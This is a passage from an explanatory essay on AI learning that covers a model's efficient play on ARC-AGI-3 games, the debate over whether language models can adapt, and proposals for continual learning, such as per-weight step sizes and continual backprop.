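On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's tests, so it didn't win by trying everything. It wrote down how each game worked as logical rules in a shorthand it made up, recording for example how long each moving part was and what each control did to it. These notes amount to a model of what will happen if the player acts, which Sutton had said language models lack. Because the games' rules were unknown, GPT-6 Astra could hardly have been so efficient without revising its guesses when an action had an unexpected result.

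These results are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't adapt. They even fit Silver and Sutton's definition of RL, since a footnote in their paper allows an agent to adapt "by any means", including in-context learning from the environment's feedback.

Marcus (2026), who had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, was impressed too in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. But he pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the system worked or how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Because of this secrecy, outsiders also can't tell how much the model had practised on similar games.

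Results from weaker models suggest that the ability doesn't come automatically with skill at puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles that don't require interaction, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The right program around a model can make up for some of this. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's mid-year contest with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lab went on to win the final contest with 72.56%.

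### Learning that lasts

Playing a game does not change GPT-6.2 Astra's weights, so if it plays again without its notes, it has to work out the rules again. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. If the model had this ability, what it learned in one game or job would change how it approached the next. Sutton and Javed think continual learning requires changes to the weights.

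A long enough memory might substitute for learning from experience. In his conversation with Karpathy, Patel compared how much a model stores per token in its weights and in its working memory of the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can hold only about 0.07 bits per token of training text. It stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its prompt, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy likens the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the prompt to working memory.

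Storing that detail for a prompt of a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the roughly 140 gigabytes of the weights. Summaries and notes save space but leave things out, and the model has to predict what it will need. This worked well for games, but nobody knows whether it would be enough for a job in which useful experience builds up over years.

Changing the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, because training on one new example also alters weights that older skills depend on. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, avoids this by updating its autocomplete model on large batches of data from many users. Javed counts this as continual learning, but this method can't teach one person's copy of the model something only that person needs.

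Oak Lab's remedy is to give every weight its own step size. In training, each weight w_i changes according to

w_i ← w_i − α_i × ∂L/∂w_i

where L is the loss and α_i sets how far that weight moves. If α is 0.00001 for a weight that many old skills use and 0.01 for one that few use, the same error signal moves the first a thousand times less. The network would learn these step sizes as well as the weights. Oak Lab also plans to use continual backprop, a method that keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety that a network starts with.

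Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" and hopes to show this within a couple of years. Javed doesn't think developers can simply apply the method to an existing model, because a network has to start learning how to learn at the beginning of its training, and expects the new systems to perform worse than today's at first. The training could still include text, so the method's success would not show that GPT-4's builders were wrong to start with text.

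Steven Byrnes also argues, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitating people who have it. If developers build a system that collects its experiences and trains on them, the continual learning comes from the program that updates the weights, not from the imitation. This is a good reason to think prediction alone won't produce continual learning, though the program could still start with a pretrained model.

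In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that there is little point in teaching models Excel and web browsing in advance if they will soon learn on the job, and that general AI is not imminent if they won't. The ARC-AGI-3 results fall between these possibilities. Models can now learn on the job during a game, but any learning that lasts beyond it depends on what the surrounding software saves.
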